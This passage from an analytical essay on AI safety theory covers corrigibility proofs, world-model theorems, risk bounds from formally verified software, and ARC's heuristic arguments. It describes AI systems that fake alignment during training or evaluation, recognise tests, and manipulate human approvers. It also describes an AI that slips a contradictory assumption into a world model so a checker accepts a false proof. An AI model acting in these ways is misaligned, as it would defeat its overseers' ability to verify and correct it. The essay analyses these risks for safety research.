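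Two of Nayebi's other results do clarify the concept. One is that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An agent can obey every shutdown command and still do more harm than good, for instance if nobody notices that it needs stopping, and a disobedient agent can be beneficial. Nayebi's agent is guaranteed to be beneficial only if its supervisor always switches it off when that would be better in expectation, which is hard for someone who understands less than the AI does. The other result is that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. Nayebi recommends checking over a limited number of steps instead, because that is feasible.

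Researchers have proposed many more formal definitions of accepting shutdown since 2015. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) proved that a safety layer works in "non-hostile universes" and published a simulator with the proofs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person, and requires that blocking a shutdown command is never the AI's best move. Thornley's definition forbids the agent to cause its own shutdown, while Thorstad's allows it.

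Of the four products, work on corrigibility has produced formal definitions, theorems about idealised models, and part of a clear concept. It clarified the concept mostly by exposing questions that the informal idea had left open. MIRI claimed no more than this in 2018, when it listed an early statement of the corrigibility problem among its contributions. None of these results is a machine-checked proof about an AI that somebody has built.

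### Must a capable agent model its world?

The second case began with a dispute about whether AI needs a world model, an internal picture of its surroundings. In the 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent machine could respond directly to its surroundings without one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that is good at enough long tasks must have a world model, at least if that means information about what each action is likely to do.

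In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published what became known as the good regulator theorem. Richens and colleagues point out that its proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller always does the same thing in the same state. A controller that does one thing in every state meets that description and need not model anything, so the proof doesn't support the common reading that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

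Richens and colleagues define their terms more carefully. The environment has a finite number of states, and *P* is the probability that an action in one state leads to another. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on their errors. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, the agent might have to reach a workshop, pick up a tool and then repair a machine. An agent counts as general if, for every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. This definition depends only on how well the agent performs, not on how it works inside.

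The theorem is that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out each *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

The method is to infer probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot pushes a door that sometimes sticks. In a simplified version, we ask the robot to make one of two things happen in 100 pushes. Either the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. The robot must commit to one option with its first move, and a competent robot picks whichever is more likely. If it switches from the second option to the first when *k* reaches about 30, the door probably opens on about 30% of pushes. We can infer that number from the robot's choices even if the robot never represented it anywhere.

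With *n* = 101, *δ* = 0.1 and *P* = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.075. It shrinks as the agent becomes capable of longer tasks, even if the agent often fails at them. A separate theorem shows that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the error bound did not apply, but the method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities.

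Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract an AI's world model and use it to check whether the AI's plans are safe. That would help anyone trying to write a safety proof, but the error limit is too loose for rare events, and many catastrophes that people want to rule out would be rare. If *P* is one in a thousand, the error with the same *n* and *δ* can be nearly five in a thousand, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still count as general.

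The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other. This excludes any environment where something irreversible can happen, including extinction or the agent's own permanent shutdown, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a first critical try. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion holds without this assumption.

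Other researchers have read the result as advice about how to build AI. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, then trains a language model to simulate an agent's surroundings. Building a simulator may be a good idea, but the theorem implies that a sufficiently general agent already has the information without one. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have shown a model exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense. The term "world model" is also ambiguous. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for video generators, learned simulators and other predictive systems, and even for what an agent's policy contains implicitly.

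### The forest and the chessboard

Soares had asked why a hunter-gatherer who believes in forest spirits is reasoning about the real world but a chess program isn't. The theorem helps explain the hunter-gatherer's case. If he can track an animal for days, set traps and return home, he must be able to predict fairly well what his actions will do. On this definition, his model is as accurate as those predictions, and his belief in spirits matters only if it makes him predict badly.

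The theorem doesn't help with the chess program. An agent that could reach any arrangement of pieces that the rules allow would have an excellent model of an environment consisting of a chessboard. The theorem applies to whatever set of states the researcher chooses, and it doesn't distinguish states of a board from states of a planet. Soares wanted to know when a system's model extends to things like its own hardware and the people who can switch it off. Richens and colleagues show how to measure how well an agent predicts a given environment, but somebody still has to choose the environment.

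A formal definition of agency has a similar problem. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A mouse that runs left to get cheese would count as an agent if it learned to run right instead when ice on the floor made it slide the opposite way. A rock that happens to dam a stream wouldn't count, because it would stay where it was even if staying there no longer blocked the water.

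Researchers can test whether a system meets this definition by changing its surroundings and watching what it does. The definition excludes the marble in a bowl. But whether a system qualifies depends on what they count as part of it. A controller that turns on a tank's pump at a fixed water level won't adapt if somebody rewires the pump to drain the tank. The controller together with the engineer who designs it would adapt, because she would write a different rule. The same question arises for a trained neural network, which may adapt only if its developers train it again.

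*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises several objections to Kenton and colleagues' method. They use causal diagrams with extra variables for the mechanisms that produce behaviour, such as how slippery the floor is. The method finds an agent in the mouse diagram with those variables, but none in essentially the same diagram without them. It also assumes that some variables represent what an agent values, and it gives a yes-or-no answer although agency seems to come in degrees. The paper instead scores a system by how well people can predict its behaviour if they assume it pursues a goal.

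An AI that learns to play chess could count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, since it would learn different moves if the rules changed. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish the chessboard from the real world either. Of the four products, the work on world models and agency has again yielded formal definitions and theorems about idealised models. It has also produced a clearer concept of what it takes to model a given environment, but not of what makes an environment the real world.

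## Proof without conceptual clarity

To prove that an AI won't seize power, someone would have to define seizing power, which would raise questions that the definitions of agency and world models leave open. A company could avoid those questions by proving something narrower. Engineers have proved narrow properties of encryption, compilers and operating systems for decades, leaving a record of how proofs fail and what they achieve without a theory of agents.

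### Where the remaining risk lies

A proof is worth no more than its specification and its world model. Suppose a system comes with a proof that it violates its specification with probability at most *ε*, and it causes serious harm anyway. At least one of these must be true:

- The specification did not rule out that harm.
- The world model was wrong.
- The proof was wrong, or the checker accepted it by mistake.
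- Nothing else went wrong, but the system violated its specification. The chance of this is at most *ε*.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, even if the events are related. So

P(harm) ≤ *p*<sub>spec</sub> + *p*<sub>model</sub> + *p*<sub>proof</sub> + *ε*,

where the first three terms are the chances of the first three failures. Take some invented values: 10% for the specification, 5% for the world model, 0.01% for the proof and checker, and 0.1% for *ε*. The total is 15.11%. A far better verifier that made *ε* a thousand times smaller would only lower this to 15.01%, whereas halving the chance of a bad specification would lower it to 10.11%.

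The 10% is an upper limit, and the true risk may be much lower. A gap in a specification does harm only if something finds it. A water tank's controller doesn't search for gaps, so perhaps only one in a hundred would ever matter, which would reduce the risk to 0.1%. An AI that searches through many plans for the one that scores best is more likely to find a gap, because breaking an unstated rule is often the easiest way to score well. The calculation is therefore a better guide to the risk from a capable AI than to that from a tank.

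The proof can still be very valuable. Without it, there might be a 50% chance that a bug would make the system violate its specification even if the world model were right, and the ceiling would be about 65%. The proof removes nearly all of the risk from such bugs, so further work on the verifier achieves little.

Nobody can measure the first two terms the way a factory measures defects. In *BP*, a paper about what proofs contribute to computer security, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) discuss treating a proof as a probabilistic guarantee, with estimates of how likely its assumptions are to match reality. They doubt anyone can make such estimates without a great deal of data. The sum is still useful for deciding where to look. They quote an earlier remark that a formal guarantee "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions", which is helpful if people then examine the assumptions.

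### When provable security failed

Cryptographers call a scheme provably secure if they can show that it meets a formal definition of security. In a 2013 article for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, collected cases where such schemes failed. In the attacks that Rivest and Bleichenbacher found, the specification left out something the attacker could do or see.

Other failures come from the world model. Security proofs usually treat a computer as something that turns inputs into outputs, but a physical computer also uses power and gives off radiation. An attacker can sometimes break the system by measuring these. The proofs also assume that some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, is too hard to solve, which nobody has proved. If someone found a fast way to factor, Rabin's system would no longer be secure, even though his theorem would still be true.

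A machine checker would have rejected Boldyreva and colleagues' faulty four-page proof but would have made no difference in the other cases. Muehlhauser chose his examples to make a point, so we can't infer from them how often each kind of failure happens.

He expected AI to be harder than cryptography, because specifying what people want from an AI involves "a heavy dose of philosophy", and humans are bad at philosophy. He still concluded that an AI might work if somebody proved it correct, and definitely wouldn't otherwise. His examples give more support to the claim that a proof might be enough than to the claim that one is necessary. As Shah observed about catching flights, people safely rely on plenty of things without a proof.

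### Bugs in verified software

The seL4 kernel decides which programs may use which parts of a computer's memory. In Klein (2009), its developers assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and proved everything else. For some processors, they have since dropped the assumption about the compiler by using automatic tools to check its output. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, which include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, 1,200 lines of boot code, the hardware, and devices that write to memory directly. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead.

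In November 2012, a team finished a proof, which took 3.5 person-years, that the seL4 kernel prevents unwanted flows of information between programs it is supposed to isolate. The team warned that the proof might not cover a processor with extra registers (small stores of data) that the kernel never read and forgot to clear. Murray and van Oorschot recount that within a month Anna Lyons found a channel much like this on the processor for which the team had verified seL4. The kernel failed to reset one small piece of the processor's state when it switched between programs, so one program could conceivably use it to signal to another. The hardware model left that state out because the kernel never used it. The team had described the gap correctly in general terms without realising that their own system had it.

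Modern processors predict what a program will do next and start doing it early. Even wrong predictions leave traces in the processor's cache. Spectre, an attack that became public in January 2018, used these traces to infer secrets. Proofs about software had usually ignored this behavior. The proofs about seL4 were still valid, but their model of the processor left it out.

A flaw in seL4's specification is harder to document. Participants in an anonymous forum discussion, *The SeL4 Microkernel*, describe a case in which the kernel overwrote part of a message it had just created. By their account the specification allowed this, so the developers had to change the proof as well as the code. The thread is weak evidence, and its participants disagree about how serious the flaw was. But one of them reasonably asks whether, if a bridge built to a specification collapses, it helps to say that the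 specification was wrong.

Changes that make a system easier to prove things about can also make it worse in ways its specification doesn't cover. Murray and van Oorschot note that the proof about information flow requires seL4's users to turn off interrupts, the signals devices send when they need a program's attention. Programs must then keep checking the devices instead. The team also gave seL4 a new way of dividing processor time, which made the proof possible but might have let information leak through timing in new ways.

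The most systematic evidence comes from distributed systems, in which several servers keep copies of the same data and have to agree even when machines crash or messages go missing. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three such systems that came with machine-checked proofs. They found 16:

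| Where the bugs were | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shim layer is unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The proofs relied on assumptions about its behavior that turned out to be false. Chapar's algorithm, for example, needs a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its servers communicated in a way that could lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived twice, it could overwrite a newer one. A worse bug in Verdi's shim let a client hide extra commands inside an ordinary request for data, after which other requests returned the wrong values.

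One specification bug was that IronFleet's specification didn't require servers to carry out each request exactly once, so a system that added the same payment to an account twice could have satisfied it. The bugs in the verification tools suggest that 0.01% may be too optimistic for *p*<sub>proof</sub>, since two of the three could have led IronFleet's tools to report that an incorrect program was correct. Both were in the software around the proof checker, where a faulty script can misreport the result of even a small, trustworthy checker.

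Most of the bugs were in components of only a few hundred lines, which had to match assumptions made elsewhere. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for these components that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. This is encouraging for ordinary software, where anyone can duplicate a message on a test network and see what happens, but less so for a first critical try, where the most important assumptions may be about how an AI behaves once it could win.

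### What the proofs prevented

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, and found none. Even mature unverified systems have many such bugs. The three verified systems were research prototypes, and the researchers didn't look for bugs in the operating system or the hardware. Still, finding no protocol bugs is impressive, because protocols are the part that programmers find hardest to get right.

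Compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions for a processor, provide a similar comparison. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found over three years of testing compilers on randomly generated programs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translations do what the original program does. According to a passage from the paper quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), all the other compilers had bugs in the "middle end", which rewrites programs to make them faster, but CompCert had none there. Its failures must have been in other parts.

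Later tests found a different kind of problem. After CompCert's developers added a larger type of integer, the same testing tool found cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error, according to a reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* that appears to be by a CompCert developer. CompCert's main theorem is that any translation it produces is faithful. The theorem doesn't guarantee that CompCert will produce a translation, so it would also be true of a compiler that rejected every program. This gap does little harm, because a programmer who gets an error message knows something is wrong.

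Verified software has also survived deliberate attacks. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis published by ARIA in May 2026, reports that components such as seL4 withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, during the HACMS programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. This succeeded partly because engineers don't have to verify everything. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* explains that a correctly configured kernel stops untrusted code from affecting trusted code on the same computer, so engineers can run a large unverified program without endangering a small verified one.

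Chlipala argues in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* that even a weak specification can prevent a lot of harm. Many attacks exploit buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Suppose a program is supposed to find the shortest route between two points on a map. Engineers could prove that it returns the shortest route, that it returns some route, or only that every place it lists is on the map. If an attacker can use an overflow to make the program do almost anything, none of these theorems is true. So proving even the weakest one rules out the attack, although the specification doesn't mention attacks.

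This is an exception to the claim that a proof protects people only from harms they thought to specify. It works because the attacker has to break the program's ordinary behaviour to do damage, which a capable AI might not need to do. A plan for taking over a company could list only places on the map, make every payment on time and never write past the end of a buffer. Chlipala also accepts that Spectre got round earlier proofs because their specifications left out timing.

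### Dickson's critique and Omohundro's replies

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that advocates of provably safe AI were promising guarantees that nobody has for any physical system. He was criticizing the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues and the earlier proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro.

Dickson's main objection is that mathematicians prove things about symbols, not about the world. NASA engineers verified software for the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but this showed only that bugs in the code would not make it fail, not that it would land. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

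He then argued that the threats people worry about most are too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he wrote, engineers would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Engineers would also need detailed measurements of a body to start from. He expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and measurements, and an AI capable of supplying those might already be dangerous itself.

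Even a perfect proof would not show that the machine in front of you matches it. A buyer can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser, but not whether the manufacturer wired their machine differently from the one the proof describes. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can inspect even less.

Steve Omohundro replied that Dickson was attacking proposals nobody had made. He and Tegmark wanted a biosafety board to approve a list of DNA sequences, and they wanted a proof that the synthesiser can't make anything else. This answers the objection about simulating bodies, because the specification involves only DNA letters and a list, and no machine has to work out which DNA is dangerous. But the board still has to decide which sequences are safe, and the proof doesn't help with that.

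Omohundro also pointed to the world's roughly five million bridges. Engineers have precise rules for designing them, and failures are so rare that they make the news. A computer could check that an AI's bridge design follows those rules and issue a certificate that anyone could verify.

Another participant objected that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stay up. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and exploit what they leave out. Omohundro agreed that current engineering standards would not withstand a powerful adversary, and said this was why people need proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. Such proofs would help, but someone has to specify the class, and Rivest found a class of adversaries that Rabin's proof did not cover.

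They also discussed the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A participant asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. A model at the level of basic physics would be impossibly complicated, but on a circuit diagram the power never fails, so the proof would be trivial. Another participant pointed out that even a provably safe design doesn't stop managers from cutting corners, shipbuilders from being careless or crews from ignoring the manual. Omohundro conceded that nobody can prevent every physical failure. He wanted to bound how often failures happen, limit the damage, and keep provably reliable records of how each part was made and maintained.

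Dickson is right about the strong claims. Tegmark and Omohundro subtitled their 2023 paper "the only path to controllable AGI", but a list of approved DNA sequences doesn't control an AGI. In his replies, Omohundro describes a more modest and more plausible goal of building infrastructure that an AI can't easily break into. When someone asked whether he hoped to prove that a system like a human brain would always act safely, he said he was focused on protecting infrastructure. The same person suggested that a rogue AI could build its own hidden factories underground or in space, a problem Omohundro called potentially huge. His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before that would be the most dangerous.

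### Proofs that need no theory of agency

The best defence of proof without conceptual clarity is that most useful proofs aren't about agents. Engineers who verify a compiler don't need to know what a goal is. If people accept an AI's work only when it comes with a checkable proof, they may not need to know what the AI's goals are either.

How far this goes depends on the task:

| Artefact | What engineers might prove | Harm the proof would miss |
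|---|---|---|
| Sorting program | The output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input | Almost none |
| Operating-system kernel | No program changes memory without permission | Secrets that leak through timing; permissions that somebody set wrongly |
| DNA synthesiser | It makes only sequences on an approved list | A dangerous sequence the board approved by mistake; harmless pieces that somebody joins together later |
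| Power-grid controller | Voltage and frequency stay within limits | The controller keeps within the limits by cutting off a hospital |
| Chatbot | It never produces certain phrases | True statements that mislead people |
| AI that runs a company | A person approves every payment | The AI manipulates the person who approves payments |

The defence works well for the first three. Their specifications refer to numbers, memory addresses and letters of DNA, which a computer can compare exactly. They miss some harms, but these are limited, and people can look for them separately. The power grid is harder because somebody has to decide who should lose electricity in a shortage, but engineers and politicians can decide that without a theory of agency.

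It works badly for the last two, because the harm depends on what people come to believe. Dickson noted that a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, and no list of forbidden phrases or pictures would cover such cases. To forbid manipulation, engineers would need to distinguish it from honest persuasion, which is one of the confusions that deconfusion is supposed to resolve. Until somebody does, the approval rule can provably hold even while the AI manipulates people into approving what it wants.

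Omohundro would respond by keeping AI away from such tasks. In his view, an AI that accepts only formal specifications and returns only solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. This seems wrong, or at least very far from how people use AI. Someone who asks for medical advice or a business strategy usually can't say exactly what would make the answer good, and finding out is part of what they want help with. A company that restricted its AI like this would lose most of its customers to competitors that didn't.

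Narrow proofs could still make a catastrophe less likely. If an AI's easiest route to power runs through stolen passwords and insecure servers, verified software would close off that route, whatever the AI wants. But concluding that the AI can't do serious harm would require knowing that every route is closed, including routes through people. Because that claim covers the whole world, proving it would require a far larger world model than any of these narrow proofs use.

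### Cheap proofs

The main practical objection to proof used to be how much work it took, and AI is removing that objection. Ammann writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months. Her example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit without help, a job estimated to take a human engineer between two and 17 weeks. Ammann says that people's ability to verify code has not kept up with AI's ability to write it, but she also cites work published in 2025 on AI systems that write formal proofs, including one that reasons at the level of the mathematical olympiad. ARIA's programme, which changed direction partly because AI had advanced so quickly, now aims to let large groups of AI agents produce verified software far faster than people can.

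Making proofs easier to produce would reduce some of the doubt about world models. seL4's developers think that engineers could in principle verify the assembly code, boot code and hardware management that their proofs took for granted. Chlipala adds that when engineers verify a program together with the processor that runs it, they no longer have to trust the processor's manual. If the formal version of the manual contains a serious mistake, the proof of the combined system will fail. If four of the world model's five percentage points in the invented example came from unverified software, verifying that software would lower the total from about 15% to about 11%. Most of the remaining doubt would come from the specification, and one percentage point would come from the physical world.

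Ammann draws the same conclusion. As verification becomes easier, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people will need to examine these carefully. She cites a March 2026 paper in which S. K. Lahiri calls turning people's intentions into formal specifications a "grand challenge". ARIA is funding tools that would help people say what they want and show them edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. It is starting with cybersecurity, where Ammann sees an urgent need and HACMS had already shown that verified components could survive attack. Cybersecurity is also one of the areas where specifications are easiest to write.

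People will have to do much more reading. According to Murray and van Oorschot, Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. If AI agents produced 50 theorems of that difficulty every week, it would take 50 people like Pierce to understand them.

People would also gain less of the understanding that Wentworth looked for in a proof, because they would not have written it themselves. When the engineer couldn't prove that her tank was safe after the leak, she learned that she needed a bigger pump. An AI could report the same failure, but it could instead find another assumption that makes the proof succeed.

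A careless or dishonest AI might, for example, write a world model in which people always draw at least 6 units of water from the tank and never more than 5. No amount satisfies both conditions, so every claim about the tank follows from them, and the checker would accept a proof that the tank stays full with the pump switched off. A simple test for contradictions would catch this, but it would miss a consistent but false assumption, such as that nobody ever draws more than 3 units. Murray and van Oorschot call the human version of this a "moral hazard", since people can make a security proof easier by assuming a weaker attacker.

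So it matters who writes the specification and the world model. The checker catches an untrusted AI's mistakes in the proof, but if the AI also drafts the specification or world model, people have to catch the mistakes in those themselves, and they may have no theory to guide them. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

Making proofs easier to produce has one large advantage, which is that specifications become easier to change. Murray and van Oorschot note that changing a single line of code can invalidate a large amount of formal reasoning, so the owners of a verified system have had a strong reason to leave it alone. With AI, a team that finds a gap might have a corrected specification and a new proof within a day, though on a first critical try the team would have to find the gap before the AI did.

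## Conceptual clarity without proof

Suppose researchers settle the questions that narrow proofs avoid. They agree on what an agent is, how manipulation differs from honest persuasion, and how much a corrigible AI should give up to stay correctable. A company then trains a large neural network and wants to know whether it is corrigible in this sense. Its engineers understand the question, but the answer depends on billions of parameters that were set by training and not chosen by anyone.

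The theory could be correct and still not describe this network. Suppose the engineers train with a score that rewards exactly the right behaviour. A corrigible network would get a perfect score. So would a network that wants people to deploy it as widely as possible and accepts correction during training because objecting would make deployment less likely. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, argues that an AI with this goal would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. Both networks behave identically in training, so scoring their behaviour can't favour the corrigible one.

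This is the implementation gap, and its size depends on what the theory covers. A theory that covers only ideal agents leaves a large gap. If people also understood how training shapes a network's goals, they might predict which of the two networks they would get, or find a method that makes the corrigible one more likely. That is a good reason to want the kind of theory Wentworth is looking for, which would apply to existing networks.

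### Adding the implementation gap to the sum

The bound on harm for a system with a proof can be extended to a system without one. Let *p*<sub>impl</sub> be the chance that the trained system differs harmfully from the one the theory describes. Clear concepts should improve the specification and the world model. As an invented example, suppose that they lower the chance of a bad specification from 10% to 2% and of a bad world model from 5% to 1%, and that *p*<sub>impl</sub> is 20%.

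| | Specification | World model | Implementation gap | Proof error and *ε* | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof alone | 10% | 5% | 0 | 0.11% | 15.11% |
| Clarity alone | 2% | 1% | 20% | None | 23% |
| Both | 2% | 1% | 0 | 0.11% | 3.11% |

With these numbers, proof alone beats clarity alone only because the implementation gap is assumed to be 20%. If the gap were 10%, clarity alone would give 13% and beat proof alone. The two are equal at a gap of 12.11%, and nobody knows whether a real AI's gap would be above or below that. The advantage of having both depends less on the numbers, because clarity and proof mostly remove different risks.

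The bottom row also depends on being able to prove that the trained network fits the theory. Verifiers can't yet prove anything like this about a leading language model, so for now the choice is between clarity and something weaker than proof.

### Reaching the Moon without proofs

The best argument that clarity still matters most is that engineers reached the Moon without proving that any rocket would get there. They understood mechanics, built in safety margins, and tested components on the ground. The large engines of the Saturn V rocket, for example, kept destroying themselves because the fuel burned unstably. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines and changed the design until the flame steadied by itself. They could not have predicted exactly what would work from any theory at the time, but they understood the problem well enough to know what to test.

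A proof would not have helped anyone reach the Moon without an understanding of mechanics. A team that thought spaceflight was only a matter of aim could have proved that its spaceplane always points at the Moon and still have missed. Clarity can also give people a reason not to build something. If researchers understood that a certain kind of training tends to produce an AI that only pretends to accept correction, a company could avoid that training without proving anything.

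However, the Apollo programme also tested the whole system. After a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, NASA redesigned the cabin. Apollo 8 then flew around the Moon in December 1968, and Apollo 10 rehearsed everything except the landing in May 1969. These tests were dangerous, but a failure could not have left the programme's engineers, let alone all of humanity, unable to learn from it.

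*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers therefore have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, signals inside the network, and weaker models deliberately made misaligned, and then judge how much they can infer from each result about the AI they care about.

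Component tests lose much of their value too. An AI may behave well because it recognises a test, which a rocket engine can't do, and a neural network doesn't divide into parts with separate jobs as a rocket does. Engineers used mechanics to work out which results from the ground would still hold in space. A theory of AI might similarly help them work out which results from weak systems would still hold in stronger ones, but it would have to be right about the one change they could not test in advance.

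### From theory to careful engineering

Several standards of assurance lie between having an insight and having a proof. One of them came up in an online exchange between two alignment researchers. The first thought that any plan to prove corrigibility for a system like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, was doomed. Realistic assumptions about people, including their biases, are very hard to formalise, and proofs about very large models are far beyond what anyone can do. The other replied that proof was only one part of the plan, which had four stages:

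1. Build theoretical models.
2. Combine them with experiments to get models that describe real systems better.
3. Engineer the system while keeping track of every difference between the models and reality, and make sure that each difference is small or irrelevant.
4. Test the system in many ways, including formal verification where possible, and order the tests so that each is safe if the system passed the earlier ones.

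People may also have to return from any stage to an earlier one. In the water tank example, the engineer starts with the equation for the water level. She then measures the pump and finds that it delivers between 4.8 and 5.1 units, not exactly 5. She lists the other differences between her equation and the tank, such as a sensor that responds late, and allows a margin large enough to cover them all. Finally, she tests the controller on a small tank before connecting the town. For each difference she knows about, she then has a reason to think it won't matter.

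The weakness is in the words "she knows about". The seL4 team had described in general terms the kind of gap that Anna Lyons later found in their own kernel, but they hadn't noticed it there. The fourth stage also needs a safe sequence of tests that leads all the way to the dangerous system, and no such sequence may exist if an AI behaves differently once it can win.

The two researchers agreed more than it first seemed. The sceptic thought people would need to be able to state theorems about a powerful AI, but that this was nowhere near enough.

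### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes its work as an attempt to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do. A heuristic argument, in ARC's sense, is a way to estimate how a system will behave by analysing its structure, without random tests. It doesn't guarantee that the estimate is right.

Suppose a unit in a network has an input *z* that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its output is *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. We could estimate the average output by drawing 10,000 values of *z*, which would typically give an error of about 0.006. We could also use calculus to find the exact average, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

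Calculation has a bigger advantage when the event is rare. Suppose the unit causes a disaster whenever *z* is above 5, which has a chance of about one in 3.5 million. A million random tests would have a 75% chance of missing it. The formula for the bell curve gives the probability without any sampling.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to whole networks of a simple kind. The method starts by describing the inputs by their *cumulants*. The first cumulants are the averages, the second show how inputs vary together, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. At each layer, the method calculates the cumulants of the layer's outputs from those of its inputs, using the network's actual weights. The result is approximate because the method keeps only the cumulants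 up to a chosen order. Keeping more of them can make the result more accurate but takes more computing power.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, their best method can reach a given small error with roughly *n* times less computation than sampling, where *n* is the number of units in each layer. The proof covers units that compute polynomials and holds on average over the choice of weights. They also tested the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, using the more common type of unit described above. It beat sampling across amounts of computation that spanned seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

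Heuristic arguments and proofs fail in different ways. In the earlier example of a network that subtracts *x* from *x*, a verifier that considered the two parts separately got a loose answer but a true one. A heuristic method that tracks how the parts vary together gets the variance of the difference exactly:

Var(*x*) + Var(*x*) − 2 Cov(*x*, *x*) = 0.

If the method ignored the last term and treated the parts as independent, it would wrongly conclude that the output varies more than *x* does, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. Overlooking a connection can therefore make a heuristic argument misleading, whereas it may only make a proof useless.

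This matters because training fills a network with such connections. The networks Wu and colleagues studied were random, so they could assume there was no hidden structure beyond what the method tracked. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes how ARC hopes to go further, with estimators *G*<sub>*m*</sub>(*X* | *π*) that would estimate a quantity *X* with a computing budget *m*, given an explanation *π*. For a random network *π* can be empty, but for a trained one somebody has to find a *π* that explains the structure.

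ARC conjectures that a good enough method always exists. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, calls the conjecture the "matching sampling principle": if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that exploits the system's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well. *Returning to ARC* supports a similar claim with the history of mathematics and physics, where people have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a computation, including results about bouncing billiard balls and how often random numbers are prime. The essay calls it very likely that trained networks have explanations too, but gives less than even odds that people can find them with reasonable resources. ARC hopes that gradient descent, the search process that produces the network, can also search for the explanation.

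If this worked, it would directly address the implementation gap. People could find out why a network gives true answers in training, and so predict whether it would still do so when it no longer believed it was being trained. But the essay gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI arrives. It also says that if the bet fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months, an unusually specific timeline for theoretical alignment work.

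Estimating how often a network causes a disaster would still require a definition of "disaster" and a description of the situations the network will meet. Wu and colleagues suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as places where people can write these down, but their list does not include cities or governments.

### Safety cases

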